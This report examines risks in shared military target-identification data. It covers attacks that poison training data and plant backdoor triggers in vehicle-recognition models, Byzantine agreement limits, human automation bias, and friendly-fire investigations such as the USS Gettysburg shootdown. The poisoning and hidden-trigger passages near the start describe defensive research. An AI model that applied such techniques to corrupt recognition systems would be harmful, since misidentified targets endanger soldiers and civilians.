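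These results vary so much because the experiments used different tasks, attacks and defences. A developer could not use any of the percentages as a safe limit for software that recognises military vehicles.

Overall accuracy can also hide the damage. In *Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2025), the attacker relabelled examples of malicious activity as harmless. The trained system then missed attacks but still classified harmless activity correctly, so much of its output looked normal. The military equivalent is identifying an enemy vehicle as friendly. A model that made this mistake with only one type of enemy truck, and no other mistakes, would still score 98 per cent if that type made up 2 per cent of the test images.

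A hidden trigger, or backdoor, is even harder to find. The model gives the attacker's chosen label to any image that contains a particular pattern but classifies ordinary images correctly, so a test that uses only ordinary images cannot reveal the backdoor. In *Noise-Aware and Dynamically Adaptive Federated Defense Framework for SAR Image Target Recognition*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in federated training on radar images, including a standard collection of military vehicle images.

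Radar images are naturally grainy, and the grain can conceal a trigger. It also makes honest members' updates vary more, so a defence that rejects outliers may exclude honest members. Hou and colleagues designed a defence that takes the grain into account. They report that it gave higher accuracy on clean images and let fewer triggers work than existing defences.

An attacker can also poison a central collection of images. Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) tested this at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, using pictures of military and civilian vehicles in *AutoDetect*. They placed a visible patch in some training images so that the software would learn to mislabel objects near such a patch. The attack worked only when they poisoned a substantial portion of the images, so they questioned how practical it would be.

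The team's image collection was small because few military image sets are available, so the result is only a first indication. Existing tools for finding poisoned images performed poorly on this collection. The team's own tool separated poisoned images from clean ones better. The team also expects testing to expose any poisoning that makes the software fail completely on one class of vehicle.

A pool as large as Ukraine's probably has some protection, since an adversary would have to corrupt a great many clips to affect a substantial portion of it. The protection may be weaker for a rare vehicle type that appears in only a few hundred clips. Developers can also keep a separate set of carefully checked images and test every new model on it, type by type. That would catch many labelling errors, but not a trigger that is absent from the test set.

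### How many liars a group can tolerate

Suppose vehicle A sends a label to the rest of the team. Every honest vehicle must end up with the same label even if one member lies, and if A is honest, that label must be A's. Computer scientists call this the Byzantine generals problem, after a story about generals who must agree on a plan by messenger although some of them are traitors. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease proved that without signed messages, a group needs more than three times as many members as liars, so one liar requires at least four members and two require at least seven.

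In a team of three vehicles, one liar can leave the two honest vehicles with different labels. If A tells B that the pickup is hostile, and C tells B that A called it harmless, then either C is lying or A told them different things. B receives the same messages in both cases, so it must respond the same way. If C is the liar, B must accept "hostile", because that is what an honest A said. B will therefore also accept "hostile" when A is the liar. By the same reasoning, C must accept "harmless", the label it received from A, so B and C end up disagreeing.

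Adding a fourth vehicle, D, solves the problem. B, C and D tell one another what A said, and each takes the majority of the three versions. If A is honest and D lies, B and C each have two correct versions and one false one, so the majority is correct. If A lies, B, C and D are all honest and compare the same three versions, so they reach the same result.

Signatures remove the limit if nobody can forge them. C can forward the message A signed, and if B then holds two contradictory labels signed by A, B knows that A lied. This would also expose an attacker who sends false data to one victim and correct data to everyone else, as long as the vehicles compare what they received.

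The proof covers only whether the vehicles agree on a label, not whether the label is true. If A honestly mistakes a rake for a rifle, the procedure gives every vehicle the same wrong label. Hallyburton and Pajic also object that defences based on this theory require perfect sensing. With real sensors, an honest vehicle that misses a partly hidden object can appear to be sending false reports.

To check whether a label is true, a team needs vehicles that can observe the object. A team of ten with one captured vehicle is well within the Byzantine limit, but if only the captured vehicle and B can observe the pickup, the team has just two conflicting reports. Additional honest observers help less if they run the same recognition software, since they may share its errors. The defence by Yu and colleagues coped with four malicious cars out of five, which no majority vote could do, because it used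 the previous picture, which it treated as correct, as a reference from outside the vote.

Robot swarms that try to isolate faulty members must also judge their neighbours from imperfect data. The robots in *Bugs with Features* misclassified 10 to 20 per cent of their neighbours. At that rate, a robot in a team of ten would misjudge one or two of the other nine, and a team that excluded members on one robot's judgement could quickly lose healthy robots.

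Requiring two robots to agree before the team excludes a third would spare more healthy robots but, like the "all" rule for threat labels, would also miss more real faults.

### What carries over to military networks

Encryption stops outsiders from reading a team's messages. Authentication lets each vehicle confirm which member sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way. Together they should keep outsiders from adding a hostile label to the pool.

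Encryption and digital signatures don't stop a captured vehicle from sending false reports, because it already has valid keys. Hallyburton and Pajic make the same point about malicious insiders in general. The attacker can change the data before the vehicle encrypts and signs it, as Zhang, Jin and colleagues explain, so the false report passes every security check.

Once operators know that an enemy has captured a vehicle, they can cancel its keys. Vehicles out of radio contact will keep accepting the captured vehicle's reports until the cancellation reaches them. Cancelling the keys doesn't remove the vehicle's earlier entries from the pool. If every entry has a source tag, operators can find and review those entries. They also need to know roughly when the capture happened, because deleting everything the vehicle ever reported would remove accurate warnings too.

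Secure hardware could make it harder to tamper with a captured vehicle's software. Zhang, Jin and colleagues consider such hardware difficult to deploy and vulnerable to attacks that extract its secrets. Zhang, Zhang and Mao add that proving to other vehicles that the software is intact takes too long for real-time messages. The check might still be fast enough for stored records, which do not have to arrive within a fraction of a second.

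Capturing a vehicle can also give an attacker a copy of the recognition software. Many of the car experiments assume that the attacker has a copy, since a car needs the software to take part. If every vehicle in a military team runs the same program, capturing one could expose the weaknesses of them all.

Even perfect protection of keys and software would not stop a decoy from causing a wrong identification. The vehicle would sign an accurate report of what its sensor registered, and the network would deliver the wrong label with valid proof of its source. The same happens when a vehicle misidentifies something without being deceived. A's signature on the label "hostile" proves only that A sent it, but an operator who sees the entry marked "verified" could think that someone had checked the pickup.

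The results for attacks probably carry over to military networks better than the results for defences. Adding a false entry to a shared list is easy whether the list contains cars or threats, but the defences depend on conditions that a military team may not have. In most of the tests, several cars with laser scanners observed the same stretch of road from close range. An army that avoids laser scanners because an enemy can detect them would have to cross-check camera images, which give less precise distances.

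The car studies also overlap. Qingzhao Zhang co-wrote the studies of invented cars, small shifts and decoys, as well as the comparison of SABER with other defences, and all four use the same simulated traffic dataset, OPV2V. Their results are consistent but do not independently confirm one another.

Determining allegiance remains the largest gap. To confirm that a pickup is hostile, the team needs evidence independent of the first report, such as a separate recording of the shot, a view of the man's weapon or a check against the positions of friendly patrols. Requiring this evidence before anyone treats the pickup as a target would limit what a single captured vehicle could do, but a good decoy could still meet the requirement if a second vehicle approached it from the same side as the first.

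## Experiments on people who check a machine's identification

Military policies commonly rely on a person to catch a machine's wrong labels. If software labels a farmer's pickup as hostile, an operator has to agree before anyone fires. The law separately requires commanders to verify targets. The operator's check works only if operators reject wrong labels and accept correct ones.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer despite contrary evidence, or to miss a threat because the machine raised no alert. For example, an operator might accept A's hostile label even though the video shows a man with a rake. Algorithm aversion is unwarranted distrust of a machine's answers, such as dismissing a correct warning about the gunman's van because of one earlier false alarm.

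### A robot that disagreed at random

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested whether people would follow a robot whose advice was worthless. In each of 12 rounds of a simulated drone mission, participants saw eight aerial pictures of buildings, each marked with a symbol for "enemy" or "ally", for about two-thirds of a second apiece. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. The robot disagreed with their answer in half of the rounds, whether or not the answer was right. Participants then answered again and chose whether to fire a missile. They were never told who had been right.

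In a laboratory experiment with 135 students, participants changed their identification in 58 per cent of the rounds in which the robot disagreed. Their first answers were right 72 per cent of the time, but after a disagreement only 54 per cent of their final answers were right. The team repeated the experiment online with 423 adults, who changed their identification in 67 per cent of disagreements, and their accuracy fell from 65 to 41 per cent.

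The robot's appearance made little difference. Online, people changed their minds in 65 per cent of disagreements with a machine that showed its verdict in a text box, compared with 68 per cent for a talking humanoid. A plain label on an operator's map might be almost as persuasive as the humanoid.

Deferring to the robot was not necessarily careless. The online participants rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Someone who is right 72 per cent of the time, and believes the robot is right 80 per cent of the time, should conclude after a disagreement that the robot has a 61 per cent chance of being right. The robot had warned participants that it could make mistakes, but they had no way to find out how often. An operator who does not know a shared database's error rate has the same problem.

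The task tested memory more than recognition, and Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that it bears no resemblance to real military procedures.

### Aircraft identification in nine countries

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, on a task closer to real identification. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from an aircraft's shape whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. An AI system or a human analyst then gave an answer, which was randomly right or wrong, and participants could change their own. The instructions described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing.

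Participants switched in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Random advice contradicts people about half the time, so participants probably switched in a little under half of the disagreements, less often than in the robot experiments.

When the adviser was an AI system, the estimated switching rate was highest, at 25 per cent, among people with a middling background in AI. It was 20 per cent for those with the least background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. A low switching rate does not by itself show good judgement, because it can also mean ignoring good advice. But among people who had done badly in practice, those with more background also used the AI's advice more accurately.

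Participants averaged only 2.65 right answers in five practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so their following advice is hardly evidence of bias.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the test with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. When the AI gave wrong advice in the easier rounds, the cadets switched to the wrong answer 8 per cent of the time and the civilians 18 per cent, after adjustment for differences such as age and practice scores.

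Those rates include rounds in which the person had already chosen the wrong answer and had no reason to switch. If both groups were as accurate as they had been during practice (77 per cent for cadets and 52 per cent for civilians), the cadets gave up a right answer roughly one time in ten and the civilians roughly one time in three.

The study also reports algorithm aversion in about 44 per cent of rounds for cadets and 45 per cent for civilians. These figures probably overstate distrust, because they appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice. They would therefore include rounds in which people were already right, received the same answer from the AI and kept their own.

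Military training may explain some of the cadets' advantage, but the comparison cannot prove it. The cadets were better at identifying aircraft, knew more about AI, and took the test in 2025, three years after the civilians.

### Trained operators and long shifts

A US Navy experiment more closely resembles the work of checking threat labels. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, tested 36 active-duty personnel formally trained to find threats on the sea floor. The participants searched sonar images in four sessions during about 24 hours without sleep. In three of the sessions, software circled possible targets, and the participants accepted or rejected each circle.

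In their first session with the software, operators accepted 27 per cent of its wrong cues and rejected 22 per cent of its right ones. Fatigue did not clearly change either rate, but it made operators' confidence a less reliable sign of their accuracy. By the last session, they were more confident in their false alarms. Rested operators found 79 per cent of targets with or without the software.

In the earlier example of 10,000 objects, one sensor flagged 90 hostile objects and 495 harmless ones. An operator with the Navy group's rates would accept about 70 of the hostile objects and 133 of the harmless ones. An accepted object would have a 35 per cent chance of being hostile, up from 15 per cent for a flagged object, but the operator would reject about 20 real threats. A second independent sensor would have raised the chance to 77 per cent. This is only an illustration, because sonar images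 differ from video of a farm road. It also assumes that the operator's mistakes are unrelated to the software's, but a tired person may also mistake a rake for a rifle when the software does.

Wrong suggestions from a machine can make even experienced professionals much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, so that the radiologists would trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82 to 46 per cent among the most experienced.

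Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Operators who have accepted hundreds of correct labels from a shared database may therefore be poorly prepared to catch a wrong one.

Heavy workload could worsen the problem. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, had 17 military aviators manage several simulated flight tasks at once. The aviators were more likely to follow prompts to use automation when their workload was higher. Their stated trust in automation did not predict how much they used it. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a study of advisers for ethical decisions in the military, participants wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals. Such statements may not predict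 whether they would accept a machine's "hostile" label under pressure.

Most of this research has similar weaknesses. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of experiments on human reliance on AI, found that researchers in about half of the studies acknowledged the limits of testing lay people on tasks outside their expertise. About a third of the studies used simulated AI. The robot and aircraft experiments used volunteers and simple images, and no mistake could hurt anyone. None of the experiments recreated the pressure on the watch team of the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which shot down a US Navy fighter in 2024. Fear and urgency could make people defer to the machine more, but real consequences could make them check more carefully. The experiments also included a high share of wrong advice, whereas an operator may work a whole shift without seeing a wrong label.

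### Blaming one vehicle or the whole fleet

If A mislabels the pickup, the operator has to decide whether to distrust only A, or B and C as well. *System-Wide Error Attribution in Multi-Vehicle Operations* (Biltekoff, Chancey and Politowicz, 2024), written for NASA, describes this problem but reports no experiment. An operator who blames the whole fleet for one vehicle's fault may ground healthy vehicles, while blaming one part for a wider fault leaves unsafe vehicles in operation.

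When one device fails, people without expertise often lose trust in unrelated devices too. *Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust* describes an experiment in which people judged an airliner whose oxygen masks had malfunctioned. In most cases, their trust in the aircraft's other, unrelated automated devices fell nearly as much as their trust in the masks.

Fighter pilots were more selective about which machines they trusted. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) reports that US Air Force researchers had 13 experienced pilots monitor four drones at a time in a cockpit simulator. When one drone made errors, the pilots did not significantly lower their trust in the others. Joseph Lyons, who led the study, cautioned that the sample was small and that other researchers need to repeat the experiment.

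The pilots' approach is right when the fault is confined to one vehicle, such as a dirty lens or a bad compass, but wrong when the fault is in software that every vehicle runs. The operator should then also doubt what B and C report about similar objects, even if neither has made a visible mistake. To decide which other reports to doubt, the operator needs to know which sensor and software version produced the label. A source tag could include that information, but a display that shows only "hostile" leaves it out.

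### When several vehicles agree

None of these experiments tested whether agreement among several machines persuades people even when all the machines rely on one source. An operator of a shared database would face this situation whenever B and C display a label copied from A.

The closest evidence comes from experiments by Holbrook and colleagues with a single robot. When the robot agreed with participants, their confidence rose by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, although its agreement was random. Three copied labels might have a larger effect, but the experiments cannot show how much larger. Researchers could test this by showing operators the same three labels, sometimes from separate observations and sometimes copied from one vehicle, and measuring whether telling operators about the copying changes their decisions.

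### Training, time and displayed uncertainty

The evidence that training helps comes mainly from comparisons between groups. Cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians, and experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than inexperienced ones. Training was not randomly assigned in either comparison, so other differences between the groups could explain part of the gap.

The evidence on time is weaker. Horowitz and Kahn found that people switched slightly more often in harder rounds, but those rounds varied both the time limit and how much of the aircraft was visible, so the effect of time alone is unclear. In the robot experiments, participants had unlimited time to look at the final picture and still deferred to the robot in most disagreements. Extra time is probably more useful when an operator can use it to gather new evidence, for example by moving a vehicle to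 see the pickup from another side.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they receive advice, or showing advice only on request. They cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which prompting people to think more analytically reduced overreliance on AI. But their own participants had already committed to an answer before receiving the robot's advice, so committing first is not enough on its own.

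Information about a system's reliability can help people who know how to use it. The cadets switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while civilians of similar age switched almost equally often for both. Longer explanations may not add much. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes a study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendations, right or wrong, but made teams no more accurate than seeing only the AI's answer and its confidence.

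A displayed confidence figure is useful only if it is accurate. If the software counts copies of A's report as separate observations, a careful operator who relies on the figure will be more likely to make a mistake. Showing that every copy came from A would give the operator a reason to look for other evidence.

Withdrawing a faulty system may not end its influence on the people who used it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI system kept making its errors after its advice stopped, and applied the same bias to ambiguous images. An operator who had learned to treat white pickups as hostile could repeat the error when labelling images for the next model update, and so put it back into the software.

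## Friendly fire investigations in networked air defence

Air-defence crews firing real missiles have accepted wrong answers from machines, much as volunteers do in laboratory studies. Military investigators have reconstructed some of these incidents almost minute by minute. These cases are the best-documented failures of shared live tracks, although they do not test autonomous teams because people decided to fire.

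The fullest record concerns USS Gettysburg, a US Navy cruiser that fired at two American jets over the Red Sea early on 22 December 2024. One missile destroyed an F/A-18F Super Hornet, whose two crew members ejected safely. Another narrowly missed the other jet. The Navy released a redacted 152-page investigation in December 2025.

### The night of the shooting

Gettysburg sailed with the strike group of the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman and was responsible for defending it against aircraft and missiles. Houthi forces in Yemen had tried to attack Navy ships and aircraft more than 200 times since October 2023, according to Air Force Times. On the evening of 21 December, the strike group attacked Houthi positions for the first time. The Houthis responded with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the cruiser's crew expected.

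The crew had several ways to recognise a friendly jet. The ship's IFF equipment could query it. Link 16, the data link that connects US ships and aircraft, carries each aircraft's own report of its position and identity. A separate network, the Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), combines radar data from several ships and aircraft. The crew could also check the flight plan or ask over the radio.

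Much of this equipment had been unreliable for weeks. *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026), which is based on the redacted report, gives an average of eleven IFF failures a day on the cruiser in the week before the shooting. Five more followed in the last five hours, and the crew did not report them to the strike group. Link 16 also dropped out repeatedly.

The times below are in Coordinated Universal Time, so the shooting falls late on 21 December. Most come from Shukla's chronology, but Air Force Times places the two launches slightly later, between 23:25 and 23:26.

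| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:15 | The cruiser loses Link 16, which stays down until just after 21:00 |
| 20:03 | The strike aircraft report that they have released their weapons. Eight more threats approach, and commanders reassign some of the jets to defence |
| 21:51 | The strike aircraft are back on the carrier, while some defending fighters and tankers remain in the air |
| 23:23 | The cruiser's crew detects two incoming tracks |
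| 23:24 | The crew announces that it is engaging the first track and fires |
| About 40 seconds later | The crew fires at the second track |
| 23:25 | A legal officer on the strike group's staff notices friendly symbols on a supposed cruise missile |
| The next five minutes, almost | The officer running the staff's watch gives no order to cease fire |

Several things went wrong at once as the last jets returned, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). The team in the combat information centre, where the crew tracks and identifies aircraft, was changing shifts. A helicopter landing on the cruiser reduced the coverage of the ship's main radar. The IFF system malfunctioned, and so did the radar on the E-2D Hawkeye, an early-warning aircraft overhead.

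The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new shift did not know about the IFF fault. Crew members also believed that every friendly aircraft had landed. The two jets therefore appeared as "unknown", and the team took them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

The first jet, which had been refuelling other aircraft, was passing 2,000 feet at 300 knots and had checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. The second was five nautical miles behind. The first crew saw the launch and assumed the missile was aimed at a Houthi drone until it turned towards them. The second crew accelerated, and a second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them before exploding in the water. The Associated Press instead reports that the ship stopped the second missile shortly before impact. The cruiser's crew also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire.

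### From "unknown" to "hostile"

An "unknown" label was not wrong in itself, but it could make a track a target. Kevin Eyer, a retired Navy captain who commanded three cruisers of this kind, explains in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that ships in a group under attack must destroy anything they have not positively identified as friendly. The safety of this rule depends on how reliably the crew can recognise friends.

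Suppose four contacts approach, three friendly jets and one missile. If IFF recognises 95 per cent of friendly jets, an unrecognised contact has an 87 per cent chance of being the missile. If IFF recognises only half, the chance is 40 per cent. If IFF is not working, the lack of a reply is not evidence, and the chance stays at 25 per cent.

A shift that did not know about the fault would rely on something like the first figure. If its members also believed all their own jets had landed, they would expect any unknown contact to be hostile, whatever the IFF display showed.

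### Equipment faults

Investigators reported that the cruiser's IFF system failed intermittently in several ways. The display sometimes showed stale data or left out Mode 5 replies, the encrypted signals that identify US military aircraft. The system also failed to match IFF data with CEC tracks. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, a Navy officer told reporters that the underlying problem was "across the board" and not confined to cruisers.

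Eyer gives a more specific explanation, based on unnamed sources and written in early 2025, before the investigation came out. In his account, IFF replies, Link 16 identity reports and identifications based on an aircraft's radar emissions kept getting stuck in the software that connects the ship's IFF to its weapons, and the crew had not been warned.

If Eyer is right, three checks that looked independent all relied on one program, so a single fault could disable them together. Business Insider reports that investigators found "significant degradation" early in the deployment in the system that lets the cruiser work with other units, including in tracking and identification. This fits Eyer's account but does not confirm the details.

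Accounts differ on how much the equipment mattered. The Aviationist reports that no mechanical failures contributed, although it also describes the IFF and radar malfunctions. The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), blames poor joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion across the group, and does not mention equipment. But The War Zone quotes a passage from the investigation itself that includes the condition of the IFF and Link 16 among the circumstances behind its main finding. That passage is better evidence than a press summary.

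Faulty equipment alone probably did not cause the shootdown. More than 30 US surface warships took part in these combat operations, and the IFF problem extended well beyond Gettysburg, but this is the only known case of one of them shooting down a US fighter.

### Network failures

The three-hour Link 16 outage ended more than two hours before the shooting, so it cannot fully explain it. Eyer had heard that the jet was not transmitting on Link 16 when the cruiser fired. The investigators found a problem on the cruiser with the messages that carry an aircraft's identity. It is unclear from the public accounts whether the jet stopped sending its identity, the ship failed to display it, or both.

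CEC could have supplied another identification. Eyer wrote that it was not working on the cruiser that night and that the crew had not reported the fault. He believes a working CEC would have prevented the shooting.

Others in the group had correct information about the first jet. The carrier's approach controllers were already in contact with it, and the legal officer could see friendly symbols on its track. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes the investigators' conclusion that people on watch across the group had enough information and time to prevent the incident.

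In Eyer's unofficial account, some of that information was on the cruiser itself. One operator received a valid IFF reply from the jet before the crew reduced the radar's coverage for the helicopter. When the radar detected the jet again, somebody labelled it an incoming missile. Losing a track and picking it up again can erase a correct label, as the SIAP task force had warned two decades earlier.

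Another operator recognised the jet from its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the report got stuck in the software. On the carrier, at least one person said over the air-defence radio circuit that the jet was friendly, but not forcefully enough to be heard over the other traffic.

The group therefore held contradictory labels for the same aircraft, and the conflict did not stop the captain from firing. The software could block a shot whenever any member labels a track friendly, until a person resolves the disagreement, which might have saved the Super Hornet. But in a network with a captured member, one false "friendly" label could protect a real missile, and even an honest mistake would delay the response of a ship under attack, which may not have time to wait.

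Authority was also divided between Gettysburg's captain, who controlled missile defence, and an officer on the carrier, who controlled the defending fighters. Under command by negation, subordinates may act unless a superior overrules them, so silence from the carrier amounted to permission. Investigators found that the admiral in charge of the strike group should have stopped the second shot. He would have had about 40 seconds after the first shot to do so.

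Shukla argues that command by negation is suitable when every system works and commanders can see what is happening. Because IFF and the data links had known faults, the group needed tighter control, such as requiring permission before firing at an unknown track.

### Training and decisions

The cruiser had operated with the strike group it was defending on only seven of the 45 days before the shooting. An earlier joint exercise was planned for ten days but lasted two because the Navy was short of refuelling ships on the US East Coast.

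Nobody from the carrier's air wing could recall anyone from the cruiser's air-defence team attending the strike planning meeting. The cruiser's crew had a couple of printed slides, which left out the plan for the defending fighters. When commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defence, the cruiser's captain was surprised and called his superiors to object. A crew that did not know which jets should be in the air could easily conclude that all the jets had come back.

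*Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (Breaking Defense, 2025) reports that investigators also found the crew relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. The system showed the jets as two unknown contacts, and the crew took them for missiles because they believed that Link 16 and IFF would have marked a friendly aircraft. This resembles automation bias, although the system had not labelled the jets as missiles.

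Fatigue may have made it harder for the team to understand what was happening. Of the missing elements, investigators most emphasised "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up, and persisting, when a superior is about to make a mistake. The War Zone reports that people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

### Repairs, blame and missing pages

By December 2025 the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, the combat system that links a ship's sensors and weapons, and had begun 15 training initiatives. An official credited contractors with fixing the software quickly, but the Navy has not published test results showing how much less often identification friend or foe (IFF) now fails.

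The investigation found the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" given all the information available to him. It also found that earlier decisions, some outside his control, had limited his options. He had lost situational awareness, and his team could not help him regain it. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, a senior commander who endorsed the report, accepted a share of the blame, writing that he had failed to assess the combined risk from the group's faulty equipment and limited proficiency.

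Captain Justin Hodges left command of Gettysburg in January 2025. Several outlets report that the Navy "relieved" him, a word that usually implies dismissal. The Washington Times reports that he had completed a standard two-year tour and that the public report does not show whether the Navy removed him for cause. Eyer wrote that the Navy had not removed him for cause.

The Navy withheld the names of those involved and any punishments. An official said the possible measures ranged from loss of a sailor's qualification to stand watch to proceedings under military law, according to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*. He said he felt no obligation to publish the results. Kirk Lippold, a retired commander of the destroyer USS Cole, told Task & Purpose that the public and lawmakers need to see the findings on who was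 held accountable. Without those findings, outsiders cannot tell how the Navy applied command responsibility above the level of the ship.

### The Patriot and Vincennes cases

On 22 March 2003, a US Army Patriot missile battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. According to Shukla's summary of the two national inquiries, the US board concluded that the battery classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and fired in self-defence. The Tornado's IFF was probably not working.

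The British board criticised the classification criteria, the rules for opening fire and the Patriot crew's training. It also found that the crew lacked the communications equipment to receive a wider picture of the airspace. In this case, too little sharing was part of the problem, and a track from another radar might have corrected the classification. Gettysburg had far better connections, although several were faulty.

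Nobody expected an anti-radiation missile in that area, and the low base rate gave the crew good reason to doubt an alarm for one. Shukla suggests that a deliberate pause might have given the system time to reclassify the track or the crew time to check it by other means.

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had identified the airliner as an Iranian F-14 fighter. The ship's captain, Will Rogers, later cited a mix-up over track numbers. The network had given the airliner a new number and assigned its old one to another aircraft, so anyone who asked about the old number could receive the other aircraft's height and speed.

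A later statistical analysis of the ship's data and witness testimony supported Rogers. A reused number could help explain why some of the crew remembered the aircraft descending, although the ship's recordings showed it climbing. It does not explain the whole mistake, because the crew had begun to treat the aircraft as a fighter before this confusion.

The U.S. Naval Institute reports that specialists on a nearby frigate, USS Sides, identified the airliner's civilian transponder code at almost the same moment that Vincennes fired. The frigate's captain had also noticed that the track did not behave like a combat aircraft. As in the Gettysburg shooting, another crew had better information, but this time the clearest evidence came too late to pass on.

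### The losses over Kuwait and near Hormuz in 2026

Three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, the third day of the US war against Iran. US Central Command (CENTCOM) confirmed the same day, in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot them down during an Iranian attack. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM said the cause was under investigation.

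It did not say whether the missiles came from the ground or from an aircraft. People familiar with the incident suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. It was unclear whether the American jets had their IFF switched on. A former Air Force fighter pilot told the magazine that switched-off transponders would not have justified firing at aircraft that showed no hostile intent.

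Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, reports that data compiled by the US Congressional Research Service also count the three jets as friendly-fire losses. This classification confirms in general terms who was responsible, but doesn't explain the cause. A news search in December 2026 found no published result of the investigation.

A commentary in Defense Daily argues that the allies' air-defence systems ran in parallel during the war, so no country could see the others' tracks quickly enough to coordinate its fire. If this applied over Kuwait, a shared pool might have helped, provided the American jets were correctly labelled in it. The commentary describes the coalition as a whole and is not a finding about these three aircraft.

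On 4 December 2026, the pilot of a US F-16 ejected near the Strait of Hormuz after Iranian forces launched drones and missiles at ships and US forces in the area. The next day, *Friendly Fire Believed Responsible for Downed F-16 Near Iran* (Gordon, 2026) reported that another American fighter was believed to be responsible. On 6 December, CENTCOM gave a preliminary finding of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (CBS News, *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz*, 2026).

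That finding is official but provisional. A full investigation is under way, and it is still unclear whether anything hit the F-16 before the pilot ejected (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). "Incorrect targeting" could mean that the other crew mistook the F-16 for an enemy, or that they correctly identified a threat but aimed at the wrong track. Shared data may have played no part in either case.

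### Tower 22 and the opposite error

Mistaking an enemy aircraft for a friendly one can be as deadly as friendly fire. On 28 January 2024, an enemy drone struck Tower 22, a US base in Jordan, killing three American soldiers and wounding dozens of people. Two US officials said the next day that defenders might have confused it with an American drone returning to the base at the same time. According to Baldor and Madhani (2024), in *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly*, nobody tried to shoot it down as a result.

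This false friendly is only suspected, because the officials spoke anonymously and described preliminary accounts. They also said that the attacking drone flew in low. Low-flying drones can escape radar, so the defenders may never have had a track to mislabel. Better identification would help with a mistaken label, but a missed drone calls for better radar coverage.

If it was a false friendly, it also shows the risk of holding fire for longer. That caution might have saved the Super Hornet, but it makes a crew more likely to let a real attacker through.

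### How often the same networks were right

Investigators open a case because something has gone wrong. They count the mistakes but rarely the correct identifications on other nights, so case reports cannot provide an error rate. If Gettysburg's crew had correctly recognised 10,000 returning jets before that night, two wrongful shots would give an error rate of about 0.02%. If they had recognised only 100, the rate would be about 2%.

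The available totals are poor measures of how often crews had to recognise a friendly aircraft. The 200 or more Houthi attacks in the Red Sea only give some idea of how often crews faced real threats. CENTCOM's commander said on 3 March that fighters had conducted 2,000 strikes in the war with Iran. Three losses would be 0.15 per cent of that total, but many of the jets may never have passed a Kuwaiti aircraft or missile battery, so the risk in each encounter could have been much higher.

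Counting only destroyed aircraft also leaves out misidentifications that led to failed attacks. Business Insider reports that a German warship targeted a US Reaper drone by mistake in February 2024, but that its missiles missed because of a technical malfunction.

Hindsight also makes the failure to listen look inexcusable, because investigators know that the person who called the Super Hornet friendly was right. They have not published how often similar warnings on other nights were wrong, so it is unclear whether stopping every engagement after one such warning would prevent many mistakes or mostly delay shots at real missiles.

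A navy could answer these questions by randomly sampling recorded tracks from ordinary nights and comparing each label with what the object turned out to be. The sample would need to include tracks that nobody fired on and record the state of the IFF and data links at the time. Investigators could then estimate how much a fault raises the risk of a wrong label, which they cannot do from one disastrous night.

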